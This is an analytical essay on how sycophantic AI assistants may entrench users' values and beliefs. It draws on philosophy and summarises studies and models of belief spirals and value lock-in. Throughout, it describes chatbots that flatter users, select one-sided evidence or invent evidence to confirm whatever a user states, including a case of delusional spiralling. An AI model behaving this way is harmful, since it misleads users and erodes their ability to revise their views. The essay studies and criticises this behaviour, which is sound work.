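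Under Immanuel Kant's test, people should treat others as they would want everyone to be treated. If I want to keep my ability to change my values, I should want to protect yours. This argument applies only to people who want to preserve that ability, but most people probably do, at least in the young and in anyone they disagree with.

John Rawls asked what rules we would choose for a society if we did not know our place in it. Ammann argues that we would protect everyone's freedom to revise their values, since we might turn out to be the person who needs it. That seems right, but we might equally be the person a manipulator targets, so the same reasoning also supports protection against drift. It does not settle which protection should give way when the two conflict.

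Mill's argument is inductive. People have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, and we are unlikely to be the first exception, so we should act on our best present understanding but keep a sphere of liberty in which we can change our minds. Mill was defending free speech, and later commentators extended the argument to plans of life. An anti-realist can accept it by replacing "wrong" with "committed to values that they later gave up for reasons they accept". The argument does not identify which values we will give up, so it supports keeping revision possible without favouring any particular revision.

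These arguments apply most clearly to whole societies. One agreeable assistant is a much smaller matter, and a friend who always takes someone's side is not authoritarian. But unlike a friend, a company that runs a popular assistant can change overnight how millions of people's doubts get answered. Its users have little say in this, so their position is closer to being subject to the arbitrary power in Ammann's example.

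Self-determination is also a less secure foundation than it seems. In *Value Capture*, C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes trying to explain a related harm as a violation of autonomy, then giving up. Feminist critics of idealised pictures of autonomy have stressed that people take many of their values from parents, friends and culture even when they are at their most autonomous. It is hard to state a condition that counts the bad influences as violations without counting these too. Nguyen is undecided about whether a better version of the explanation would work, and argues instead that people who help shape their own values end up with values that suit them better.

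That argument draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks that people try out values and get feedback from living with them. Boredom and dread suggest a poor fit, while interest and enjoyment suggest a good one. Nguyen took up rock climbing with the usual goal of doing harder and harder climbs, and was miserable. Climbing went much better after Nguyen changed the goal to climbing elegantly. People don't need to believe in moral facts to see that Nguyen would have lost something by ignoring the misery.

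### How explicit values narrow attention

Nguyen's paper is about value capture, which happens when someone adopts a value from outside without adapting it to their own circumstances. In its opening example, a couple on holiday in Europe skip the opera and cancel dinners because they haven't met the daily targets on their step counters. Many such values come from institutions, and Nguyen also names technologies as a source in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026).

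Value collapse, the slide towards thin objectives, is a related idea that concerns how explicit a person's values are. Nguyen (2022), in *Value Collapse*, starts from the fact that values direct attention. For example, someone who values health notices food and exercise. The more exactly a person has spelled out a value, the more sharply it separates what deserves attention from what doesn't. A fully explicit value also seems finished, as though there were nothing more to learn about what matters. Nguyen concludes that very clear values encourage closed-mindedness, and recommends more playful and aesthetic attitudes that leave room for discovery.

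Ammann explains why this makes mistakes hard to correct. Nobody can state everything they care about on the first attempt. A school that wants its pupils to become wise and curious may settle for measuring their average grades. The omission would be harmless if teachers kept noticing what the grades missed and adjusted for it. But the grades also determine what teachers look at, so they stop noticing wisdom and curiosity. An error in the stated value thus hides the evidence that would reveal it. A figure for lives saved per pound could mislead Ruth in the same way.

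Explicit values can still be useful. Grades, for example, let people compare pupils across subjects and schools, and Ammann accepts that pursuing an imperfect target can be reasonable. The claim is that making values explicit tends to narrow people's attention in practice, and Ammann allows that people might find ways to counteract this.

AI could strengthen the effect by pursuing stated values more thoroughly than people do. A person who screens job applications against a list of criteria sometimes finds a candidate who meets none of them and realises the firm has been looking for the wrong thing. An AI system that applies the same list will be better at finding candidates who match it and ignoring those who don't, so the firm may never learn the list was wrong.

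AI could also extend the effect to parts of life that nobody used to optimise. Ammann imagines George, who asks his assistant what hobby to take up or what community to join. If the assistant chooses suggestions to fit the values George presumably already has, or to make him more predictable, he is less likely to stumble on something he could not have known he would love. Suppose he has told it that he likes puzzles and quiet evenings. It suggests chess, crosswords and a chess club, and he enjoys all of them, but because it never suggests a choir, he may not find out that he would love singing in one.

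George's assistant isn't sycophantic in the ordinary sense. It hasn't praised him or changed an answer to please him, and he might rate every suggestion highly. So people's values can narrow without flattery. Flattery doesn't depend on explicit values, since an assistant can tell someone they are a good person without anyone defining what that means. It also differs from value capture because the values it reinforces come from the user. Nguyen's account therefore explains only some of what a sycophantic assistant might do, mostly where the user's views are explicit, either in their messages or in a stored profile.

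It is also doubtful that George's values are entrenched. If a colleague talked him into going to a choir rehearsal, he might join the next day. The assistant has made him less likely to find a reason to change, and if this went on long enough for him to see choirs as something for other people, his values could become entrenched.

### Should ultimate values ever change?

According to a more radical objection, nobody should want their deepest values to change at all. Philosophers have traditionally distinguished beliefs, which should change to fit the world, from values, which people try to make the world fit. One reader of Ammann's essays argued that the changes Ammann describes affect only instrumental values, which people hold as means to something else. If Ruth stops valuing a charity because it wastes money, she has learned something about means, but her concern for the people it claims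 to help hasn't changed. Even the wish for a society's norms to evolve could be an ultimate value about how other values ought to change. On this view, we would benefit from anything that kept our ultimate values from changing.

This is partly right. If Ruth's ultimate concern is for her family, she will probably serve them less well once she cares about something else, so she has a reason now to prevent that change. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, takes the agent's values as given, so it cannot treat a change in them as welcome.

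But the objection assumes that people have a settled set of ultimate values, distinct from their other values, and the reader conceded that they do not. People are confused about what they value and do not distinguish well between ends and means. Ruth may not be able to tell whether she cares about her town for its own sake or because the people she loves live there.

Ammann also points out that one can always defend the theory by supposing a deeper value that never changed. If a man comes to love poetry, perhaps he wanted pleasure all along and has found a new source of it. The same explanation would have fitted if he had taken up jazz instead, so it doesn't help us predict what he will do next. It also makes values harder to discuss. A friend who can describe what is marvellous in a poem is more likely to win him over than one who recommends poetry as an effective source of pleasure.

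The reader proposed working out what our ultimate values are and then keeping them. Working them out takes reflection, so an assistant that soothed away Ruth's doubts would be as much of a problem on this view as on Ammann's.

### Four test cases

A hypothetical abolitionist in 1840, Josiah, has a present-day assistant that agrees with everything he thinks about slavery. He is right that slavery is an abomination, but that doesn't settle whether his values are entrenched. He may have met no good argument for slavery because there is none. But like many white abolitionists of the time, Josiah also thinks that freed people should not vote. He believes that all people are equal before God, and he would admit that this counts against his view on voting. If the assistant explains the conflict away whenever it troubles him, it has entrenched that view, which is the worst part of his outlook.

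Mill thought that even a true opinion suffers when nobody contests it, because its holder loses the "livelier impression of truth" that comes from a collision with error. He also describes doctrines that survive in the mind as "dead beliefs", which never touch the imagination or the feelings. His argument is less convincing for someone who has watched a slave auction and hardly needs an opponent to keep him convinced that slavery is wrong, though it may be truer of his grandchildren, who never saw one.

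An anti-realist can say that Josiah has lost the chance to live up to a principle he already accepts, and that the assistant's agreement gave him no worthwhile support, since it would have agreed just as warmly with a slaveholder. But an anti-realist who also opposes slavery may find nothing to regret in Josiah's opposition to it.

Priya became a vegetarian three months ago after seeing a film about factory farms. Since then she has read that harvesting crops kills field mice, and noticed how much she hurts her grandmother by refusing her cooking. She takes each worry to her assistant, which tells her that she is doing a wonderful thing and that doubts are natural. She feels better and stops thinking about it. Although her value is new, it is already becoming entrenched by the definition, because she has stopped thinking about worries that she herself thought might matter.

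Encouragement is sometimes helpful. If Priya were only craving a burger, she would probably later thank the assistant for helping her resist, much as a man who has given up drinking thanks his friends. She doesn't see the craving as a reason to think eating meat is right. Her grandmother's feelings are different, and an assistant that treats every hesitation as a craving will reassure people out of some doubts that rest on real reasons. People in the middle of a hard change may not know which kind of doubt they have, so some cases will be unclear.

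Priya's case is the easiest for the anti-realist to explain. By her own standards, she had reasons to reconsider, and the assistant kept them from influencing her. She has also lost the feedback that Nguyen and Millgram describe. She might have settled on a version of vegetarianism that suited her life better, with an exception for meals at her grandmother's, or kept the strict version and understood why she held it.

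Carl's view is entrenched even though its content keeps changing. He supports a party that favours lower taxes, and he starts out wanting to cut income tax by a tenth. Two years later, after many conversations with an assistant that shares his enthusiasm, he wants to abolish the tax. When the economy grows, he concludes that the country can afford a bigger cut, and when it shrinks, he concludes that the country needs one. He would say that the state of the economy is a reason to adjust his view in one direction or the other, but he moves towards a bigger cut either way. His view therefore meets the definition of entrenchment, although comparing only where he started and ended would suggest that it doesn't.

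An extreme view is not necessarily entrenched. Another person might move just as far because the evidence kept favouring tax cuts, and would have moved back if it had not. If an experiment finds that people's views become more extreme after they talk to an assistant, researchers would still need to give them a reason to turn back, and see whether they do, before concluding that the views are entrenched.

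Carl may also be a case of value drift, if he would reject the process once he saw how it worked. For the anti-realist, the loss concerns the other things Carl cares about. He wanted his sister's clinic to stay open and his old school to keep its music teacher, and those wishes would once have limited the size of the tax cut he favoured. They no longer affect what he wants, even though he has not decided that they matter less, and he might be dismayed to notice this.

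The hardest case is Miriam, a religious believer who regards steadfastness as a virtue and has asked her assistant not to raise objections to her faith. She doesn't count those objections as reasons to revise it, so under a literal reading of the definition she can never count as entrenched. That reading is too lenient, because the members of any closed system of values could avoid being counted as entrenched if they were taught to count nothing against it.

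Her policy may still be sensible. Battaly argues that closed-mindedness is usually a vice but can be a virtue in a hostile epistemic environment. If the people around Miriam are skilled persuaders who care nothing for the truth, she may do well not to engage with them. She may also have adopted the policy after long thought and still be willing to drop it, for instance if it made her cruel or she found that her pastor was a fraud. If so, some considerations can still move her, and her steadfastness is a considered conviction about when to listen. Steadfast institutions can hear objections too. Mill observed that the Roman Catholic Church, which he called the most intolerant of churches, heard a devil's advocate before declaring anyone a saint.

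The case would be different if the assistant had talked her into the policy by admiring her faith each time she refused to discuss it. The flattery would then have produced her approval of her own steadfastness, so her approval would not be evidence that the flattery was harmless. It is better to ask whether she would still approve if she knew how she came to hold the policy. If she would not, an anti-realist can say that she has lost control over which reasons she listens to, and that she would mind this if she knew.

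But Miriam might learn all of this, reflect on it under conditions she regards as good, and still approve. Realists can still say that she may be missing the truth. Anti-realists can say that they would hate to live that way, or that her children or neighbours may suffer from it, but not that she has lost anything by her own standards.

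## How agreement raises confidence without adding evidence

Ruth thinks she owes poor strangers little, partly because she believes that aid rarely reaches them. A sycophantic assistant's effect on this belief is easier to work out than its effect on a value, because the belief is about a matter of fact and evidence can count for or against it.

Suppose Ruth is 60% confident that aid rarely arrives, so her odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Over three Sundays her assistant gives her three arguments for her belief: a report of a stolen shipment, a study of a failed well-digging scheme and a disillusioned memoir by an aid worker. She thinks she was twice as likely to hear each one if she is right as if she is wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, each argument doubles her odds, from 1.5 to 3, then 6, then 12. Odds of 12 to 1 are a probability of 12/13, or about 92%.

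But this assistant looks for arguments that support the user, so Ruth was as likely to hear three of them if she was wrong about aid as if she was right. They should therefore not change her odds, and if she knew how the assistant had selected them, she would stay at 60%. The arguments may all be accurate and her arithmetic is correct, so her only mistake is about how the assistant chose them.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates the same mistake with a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads or tails, landing heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads now depends on how the speaker chose what to report. If the speaker picked those three flips in advance, it is 89%. If the speaker reported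 every head, the other seven flips were tails and it is about 6%. If the speaker would have reported three heads from any sequence that contained them, it is about 59%, which is above 50% only because a coin biased towards tails sometimes produces fewer than three heads in ten flips. With a hundred flips, it would be almost exactly 50%. There have been far more than a hundred aid projects, so an assistant can nearly always find three failures or three successes to report.

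Real assistants are less consistent than Ruth's. Suppose half of an assistant's replies, at random, are sycophantic and always support her. The other half are honest, and support her two times in three if she is right and one time in three if she is wrong. She then hears a supporting argument with probability 5/6 if she is right and 2/3 if she is wrong, so each one should multiply her odds by only 1.25, and three should take her to about 75%. An opposing argument should still halve her odds, because only honest replies oppose her. If she knows her assistant flatters her, she should therefore give its objections more weight than its support.

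Ordinary assistants do raise objections. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that 62% of the considerations their standard chatbot raised favoured what the user was already inclined to do, with many others on the opposing side. On average, users' final choices moved away from their first inclination. Users also became more certain, even in tasks that depended on their own preferences. Rising confidence alone therefore doesn't show that an assistant has misled someone.

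### Guessing a rule with a helpful chatbot

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths work out what happens to a user who follows Bayes' rule but does not realise that the chatbot is selecting. The user starts with some evidence and tells the chatbot a hypothesis, choosing each hypothesis as often as she thinks it probable. An unbiased chatbot ignores her hypothesis and replies with data from the real process, and over many replies she converges on the truth, provided it is among the hypotheses she considers. A sycophantic chatbot replies with the kind of data she would see if her hypothesis were true. Averaged over the hypotheses that users might state and the replies they might get,

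E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Here h is any hypothesis, d₀ is the evidence the user started with and d₁ is the chatbot's reply. The equation means that the conversation leaves the average belief in each hypothesis unchanged. But an individual user keeps getting data that fit what she said, so she becomes surer of it. If a hundred people are each 60% confident of some claim, about 60 of them will state it and 40 will state the opposite. After a long conversation, nearly all of them will be close to certain of whatever they stated. Their average confidence in the claim will still be 60%, so a survey that tracked only the average would find no effect.

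To test this, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. People who suspected "even numbers going up by two" tended to propose triples like 8-10-12, which fitted both their guess and the real rule, so they learned little from hearing that these triples fitted.

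In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot supplied the triples. Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 participants online. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The first triple was 2-4-6 for everyone, and the later ones depended on the chatbot's instructions.

| How the chatbot chose triples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
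|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction about choosing (standard GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants did about as badly with the standard chatbot as with the one instructed to confirm their guesses. The standard chatbot gave them valid examples of the rule, but these rarely contradicted what they already believed. Random triples often contradicted wrong guesses, and participants who saw them found the rule five times as often. Most still failed to find it, but they became less sure of their wrong answers.

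A fifth chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about how to choose triples, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. This gives no sign that praise did more harm than the standard chatbot's choice of examples. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports a similar result for political opinions. One-sided facts accounted for the effect on people's certainty, and validation for how much they enjoyed the conversation.

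Some of the differences are less certain than they appear in the table. The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could be due to chance. More people in the random condition left without giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the confirming condition), which may have distorted the large fall in confidence. The task also took only about five minutes and involved even numbers, which people don't have deep feelings about. Batista and Griffiths think the effect could be weaker for long-held convictions, but that it could also be stronger because developers train models to avoid giving offence on sensitive subjects.

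### Why rational users can still spiral

The user in that analysis trusts the chatbot completely. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) also consider a wary user. They wanted to explain cases like Eugene Torres's. Torres, an accountant, talked to a chatbot for weeks and came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. At some point he suspected the chatbot of sycophancy, but he kept spiralling.

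Chandra and colleagues model a user's belief in a single true claim, for example that vaccines are safe. She starts out 50% confident of it. In each of 100 rounds she voices an opinion, choosing each side with probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and tells her about one. With probability π the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, inventing the evidence if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule. They call it a catastrophic spiral if she ever becomes 99% confident that the claim is false.

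The simulations covered 10,000 conversations for each value of π, which measures how often the chatbot is sycophantic. The user in these conversations assumed the chatbot was impartial. She almost never spiralled when it was (π = 0), but spiralled half the time when it was always sycophantic (π = 1). Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly above the baseline. The chatbot in this model doesn't aim to convince her of anything. A few misleading replies early on make her lean towards the false view, so she voices it more often and gets more support for it. Each piece of evidence multiplies her odds by 1.5, so she passes 99% confidence after twelve more pieces for the falsehood than against it. Her rationality doesn't protect her, because she applies Bayes' rule correctly but is wrong about where the evidence comes from.

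For comparison, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals at every level of π above zero, so feedback from the user's opinions causes some of the spirals. This feedback may be stronger in actual conversations than in the simulation, which keeps π fixed. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models became more sycophantic the more certain a user claimed to be.

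Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the number of spirals but did not end them. When the user states the false view, a truthful sycophant can support it unless both pieces of evidence point towards the truth, which happens 36% of the time. So 64% of its sycophantic replies to that view will favour the falsehood, even though 60% of all the evidence favours the truth.

Warning the user helped a great deal. The warned user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and updates her estimate during the conversation. If π is high, she soon notices, discounts what the chatbot tells her and stays unsure about the claim. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is riskier because some of its replies are informative and she cannot tell which. For values of π from 0.1 to 0.5, she still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial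 chatbot. Combining the remedies did not eliminate the problem either. Sycophantic chatbots that said only true things misled warned users more than those that made things up, probably because selective use of the truth is harder to detect.

The paper's title overstates the danger to the warned user. She has a correct account of how the chatbot works, so probability theory limits her risk. Her chance of ever becoming 99% confident of the falsehood, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, is at most 1 in 99. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a risk that small could affect a lot of people if hundreds of millions use chatbots. But in the model, most of the danger is to users who don't know how the chatbot selects what it tells them, or who don't allow for it.

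### How well people allow for one-sided evidence

People adjust poorly for one-sided evidence, even when they know it is one-sided. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students summaries of legal cases and asked them to guess how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors had read both sides' arguments, but some students read only one side's and were reminded of this for every case. Those who read only the plaintiff's arguments guessed 12.3 votes on average, and those who read only the defendant's guessed 9.5. Students with one-sided information also gave narrower ranges around their guesses than those who had read both sides, so they were more confident but no more accurate.

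In a later experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked some students to rate how strong the other side's arguments would probably be before they made their guess. The gap between the two groups fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The students had mostly failed to think about the missing arguments, rather than underrated them.

General warnings about chatbots seem to do less. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. Those who saw the banner trusted the chatbot slightly less and thought it slightly less objective, but they were not significantly less convinced that they had been in the right. The experiment doesn't rule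 out a modest benefit, since the margin of error includes effects larger than the smallest the researchers considered meaningful.

One explanation they suggest is that the warning changed people's opinion of the chatbot but left them feeling just as understood and cared for. The ideal user in Chandra and colleagues' model has no such feelings. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds a liking for flattery to a similar model, in which the user's opinion can switch between two interpretations, one of them delusional.

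The rational users in these models aren't entrenched in the strict sense, because they all still respond to evidence. If Ruth reached 92% after three supporting arguments, three equally strong objections would bring her back to 60%. But if she heard one supporting argument a week for a year and doubled her odds each time, her odds would reach several quadrillion to one. A friend's objection would then halve those odds but leave her almost as certain as before. Real people don't count arguments so mechanically, and many of the 52 arguments would repeat earlier ones. Still, someone can follow the rules of evidence throughout and end up with a belief that no ordinary conversation will change.

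### From beliefs to values

The analysis applies directly to the factual beliefs that support a value. If Ruth would give more if she thought aid worked, then an assistant that selects which facts about aid to give her also influences what she thinks she owes. It is harder to say what happens to her view that her family and town have a stronger claim on her than strangers do, since she would still hold it if she knew all the facts.

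Other people's reactions are one kind of evidence for a value. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) model moral learners as partly inferring how others weigh different people's welfare from what they do and say, then moving their own values closer to those of others. The learners also try to make their moral theories fit their own attachments. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) similarly treats people's actions as evidence that a norm exists. What other people value is a matter of fact, even for an anti-realist, so an assistant can mislead Ruth about it by being selective in what it tells her.

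Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* reports that in the study by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies to users in a conflict were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. If Omar asks about the beef stock he put in his sister's soup and the reply never mentions how it affected her, he misses something that might have changed his mind, even if everything in the reply is true.

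People also test their values on particular cases. Ruth believes that strangers have little claim on her. But she is sure that she should stop for an injured stranger on the road, even if it makes her late for her daughter's birthday, and this counts against her principle. She is equally sure that she should not leave her daughter's hospital bed to volunteer at a food bank, which fits the principle. These judgments work much like observations, so an assistant that brings up only cases like the second will make her principle look better than it is.

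Arguments fit the models less well. An ideal Bayesian has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what she knows, so an argument containing no new facts could not change her beliefs. The proofs about ideal reasoners therefore have little bearing on purely moral argument. But real people have not thought of everything, and arguments do change their beliefs. The arguments that Brenner and colleagues gave students about legal cases contained no facts beyond the background summary every student had read, yet they still changed the students' predictions. One-sided arguments had the most influence when both sides had a strong case, as they often do on contested moral questions.

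A moral realist can keep most of the analysis. If there is a fact about what Ruth owes, her judgments about cases may be evidence of it, and it makes sense to ask whether she would be more likely to hear a given argument if her view were correct. Batista and Griffiths knew the rule and could count how many participants found it, but nobody can check Ruth's answer against a known one. Researchers can see that she has become more confident, but not whether she has moved away from the truth.

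If there is no such fact, as an anti-realist thinks, it isn't obvious what Ruth would be 60% confident of. One answer is that she is 60% confident she would still hold her view after reflecting under good conditions. Whether she would is a fact about Ruth, and a one-sided conversation is poor evidence of it, because good conditions would include hearing from her best critics. On this reading, she can be overconfident about her own values in much the same way as she can about aid.

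The analogy fails if reflection could lead Ruth to more than one view, because her confidence then has no single answer to match. It also fails if the conversations change the answer. Nothing the chatbot says in Chandra and colleagues' model affects whether vaccines are safe. But five years of agreement might change what Ruth would conclude on reflection, perhaps because she has chosen her friends and planned her retirement around her view. She would then be right to feel sure that she would keep it, and the assistant would have helped to make that true. A model that measures only her distance from a fixed truth cannot detect this. Measuring from the values she would have reached five years ago doesn't work either, because it would also count anything she learned in Malawi as an error.

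Some anti-realists would say that probability doesn't apply here. If Ruth's value is an attitude, like loyalty or affection, there is no correct amount for three arguments to strengthen it. But she can still object that the assistant gave her only arguments for her own side, when she had brought it her doubts because she thought the other side might have a case.

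## How feedback between users and assistants could hold values in place

An assistant that remembers its user learns from her as well as advising her. Suppose Ruth's assistant has inferred over many Sundays that she thinks charity begins at home. When she starts to doubt this, it still gives advice that suits her old view. If that advice sways her, she keeps expressing the old view, and the assistant's picture of her changes little. Personal agents with lasting memory were in wide use by late 2026. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes one example, OpenAI's Dots, which run in the background and carry context between apps. OpenAI opened Dots to more users in December, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

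### A user, an assistant and a changing world

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, of Google DeepMind, put this loop into equations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. They treat a person's values as a point in a space with many dimensions, but one dimension is enough to see how the model works. Let V be the share of her income that Ruth thinks she owes to strangers, M the share that her assistant takes her to favour, and E the share that would be best in her present circumstances. E moves as circumstances change, for instance when a cheap new vaccine makes each donation do more good. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of other people, the equations are

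dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, which the paper calls "alignment strength". Ruth learns from her own experience at rate w, and the assistant updates its picture of her at rate λ. With the default settings (α = 0.1, w = 0.05, λ = 0.1), each step moves her a tenth of the way towards the assistant's picture and a twentieth of the way towards E.

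If E moves in one direction at a constant speed v, then V and M eventually move at that speed too, each some distance behind. The assistant's picture keeps up that speed only if λ(V − M) = v, so it trails Ruth by v/λ. Her own learning has to produce the speed v and also cancel the assistant's backward pull, which is αv/λ. So w(E − V) = v + αv/λ, and her lag is

E − V = v(α + λ)/(λw)

The table gives this lag for a drift of 0.002 per step. The last column comes from solving the same equations for a single jump in E.

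| Assistant's influence (α) | Ruth's lag behind E | The same lag in steps | Steps to make up nine-tenths of a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20 | about 46 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 | about 98 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 100 | about 240 |

A step has no fixed length, so we can't tell from the model whether Ruth would be weeks or decades behind. An assistant that learns faster does less harm. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts the lag in the bottom row from 0.20 to 0.08. The harm is also smaller than the lags suggest. In the model, someone 0.20 away from E still gets about 92% of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 99.7% for someone 0.04 away. In most of the simulations, the drift also changes direction at random and partly reverses itself, so people fall less far behind than they would under a steady drift with the same step size.

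Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under steady drift, any increase in α worsens the combined results of user and assistant. This follows almost directly from their setup, in which the assistant's picture of Ruth is always out of date and the assistant has no information about the world that she lacks. A real assistant might tell her about the vaccine, which would raise w. Tomašev and colleagues connect the result with the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's view that people whose values change should give weight to their past, present and future selves, because an assistant that learns only from the past gives no weight to future selves. Citing L. A. Paul, they add that assistants mostly have no access to the experiences that transform people's values.

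### Why people keep an outdated assistant

One might expect Ruth to drop an assistant that was holding her back. But in the model, the probability that she uses it depends only on how well it matches her:

P = exp(−γ(V − M)²)

When γ is at its default of 5 and the gap between her and the assistant's picture of her is 0.02, P is 99.8%. The gap equals v/λ and doesn't depend on α, so she sees the same close match whether her own lag is 0.04 or 0.20. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which the assistant and its user agree with each other while both fall behind.

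An index s, from 0 to just below 1, represents sycophancy. It shrinks the mismatch that the user perceives, so the exponent becomes −γ(1 − s)(V − M)². At the default settings this makes almost no difference, because Ruth already uses the assistant nearly all the time. If the assistant learned ten times more slowly, the gap between V and M would be 0.2, and Ruth would use the assistant about 82% of the time with s = 0 and 98% of the time with s = 0.9.

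However, s does not appear in the equation for V, so Ruth's values end up in the same place whatever its size. She loses only because she leaves more tasks to an assistant with an outdated picture of her. In this model, then, sycophancy hides the lag without causing it. This is partly because Tomašev and colleagues simplify a more general equation, in which the assistant's pull can depend on how much people use it, by holding use constant. If the pull were α multiplied by P, sycophancy would increase the lag, from about 0.37 to 0.43 in the slow-learning example.

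In the basic model, a sycophantic assistant that tracked Ruth's values perfectly, so that M always equaled V, would do no harm. It would exert no pull on her, and she would learn as fast as she would on her own. But the models of a single user's beliefs show that an assistant can make her surer of whatever she thinks this week by agreeing with it and finding one-sided evidence for it.

An extension in the paper's appendix comes closer to this. The user learns from a mixture, (1 − φ)E + φM, where φ is how strongly the assistant's picture of her shapes what she sees of the world. With φ = 0.5 and the other settings at their defaults, her lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18. Even an assistant whose picture of her was always up to date would double her lag, from 0.04 without an assistant to 0.08, because half of what she learns about the world would be her own opinion. As φ approaches 1, the lag grows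 without limit. So in this framework, an assistant that filters information can hold values in place even if it never falls behind its user, whereas one that simply agrees with her cannot.

### Sudden changes and slow institutions

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes in E, like those a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis might cause. In one run of 150 steps, they moved E by 1.5 units at step 30. People with α = 0.1 soon adapted, but those with α = 0.5 remained far from E and kept using their assistants throughout.

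The paper describes the second group as trapped, but the run ended only 120 steps after the shock. If the other settings were at their defaults, the equations imply that these people had closed a little over 60% of the gap by then and would have closed the rest in time. An appendix proves that, for any positive settings, the effect of every shock dies away. The paper's "value lock-in" is therefore either a slow recovery or a lasting lag behind a world that keeps changing, and not lock-in in the stricter sense, because people never stop responding. This conclusion depends on the equations being linear. In the non-linear model of *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, a user's opinion has two stable states, so someone who moves from one to the other may stay there.

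The picture changes if E depends on what people think, as it does when laws and institutions follow public opinion. Let κ be the strength with which average opinion pulls on E, and v₀ the speed at which outside forces, such as technology, would move E by themselves. E then moves at the speed

v = v₀ / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

With κ = 0.05 and the other settings at their defaults, E moves at half of v₀ if assistants have no influence, a third if α = 0.1 and a sixth if α = 0.4. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation, because people hold back their institutions as well as themselves. It would be hard to notice because people would stay close to their institutions. At α = 0.4, their lag is only about 0.03, compared with 0.20 when institutions ignore opinion. A survey would show that people were well adapted to their society, even though that society was changing at only a sixth of v₀.

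As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment, which reduces α when a user is far from E and restores it as the user catches up. In a simulated shock, this freed users whom a constant α of 0.8 had held back. But if the assistant's picture of those users stayed out of date, the assistant pulled them back once α recovered, so it also has to learn faster after a shock. The researchers warn that such rapid adjustment might cause oscillations.

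A more serious difficulty is that both adjustments depend on the distance between V and E. An assistant that could measure that distance for Ruth would already know a good deal about what she ought to think. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real assistant would have to rely on proxies.

### Many users and one model

Other people can also draw someone away from the values that suit them. Tomašev and colleagues consider two groups whose best values are +1 and −1. With the default strength of social influence and no pull from assistants, the groups settle at about +0.33 and −0.33. They settle even closer together if developers train all the assistants towards one central set of values. Even if the groups never met, a moderate pull of this kind (0.05) would bring them to +0.5 and −0.5. Assistants that learn from one another could have a similar effect, because their pictures of two strangers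 may converge faster than they adapt to either person.

These are ways for people's values to become more alike, which is different from becoming fixed. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that a shared model could cause both. They define lock-in as a state in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

Their explanation is that people count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a hundred people are estimating what fraction of aid reaches the poor. Each gathers noisy evidence and tells a shared assistant their overall opinion. The assistant pools these opinions and reports the result to everyone. Each person then treats the report as independent evidence, although their own opinion went into it. They give the assistant their revised opinions, and it pools those too.

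In the model, each of N agents, counting the assistant as one, has a private average of its own observations. It also has an aggregate belief, which combines that average with what other agents report. A trust matrix W records how much weight each agent gives to each other agent's reported evidence. An entry of 0 means that one agent ignores another, and an entry of 1 means that it takes the other's evidence at face value. In the case of interest, the assistant gives every person a weight of λ₁, every person gives the assistant a weight of λ₂, and the people don't talk to each other. (These weights have nothing to do with the learning rate λ.)

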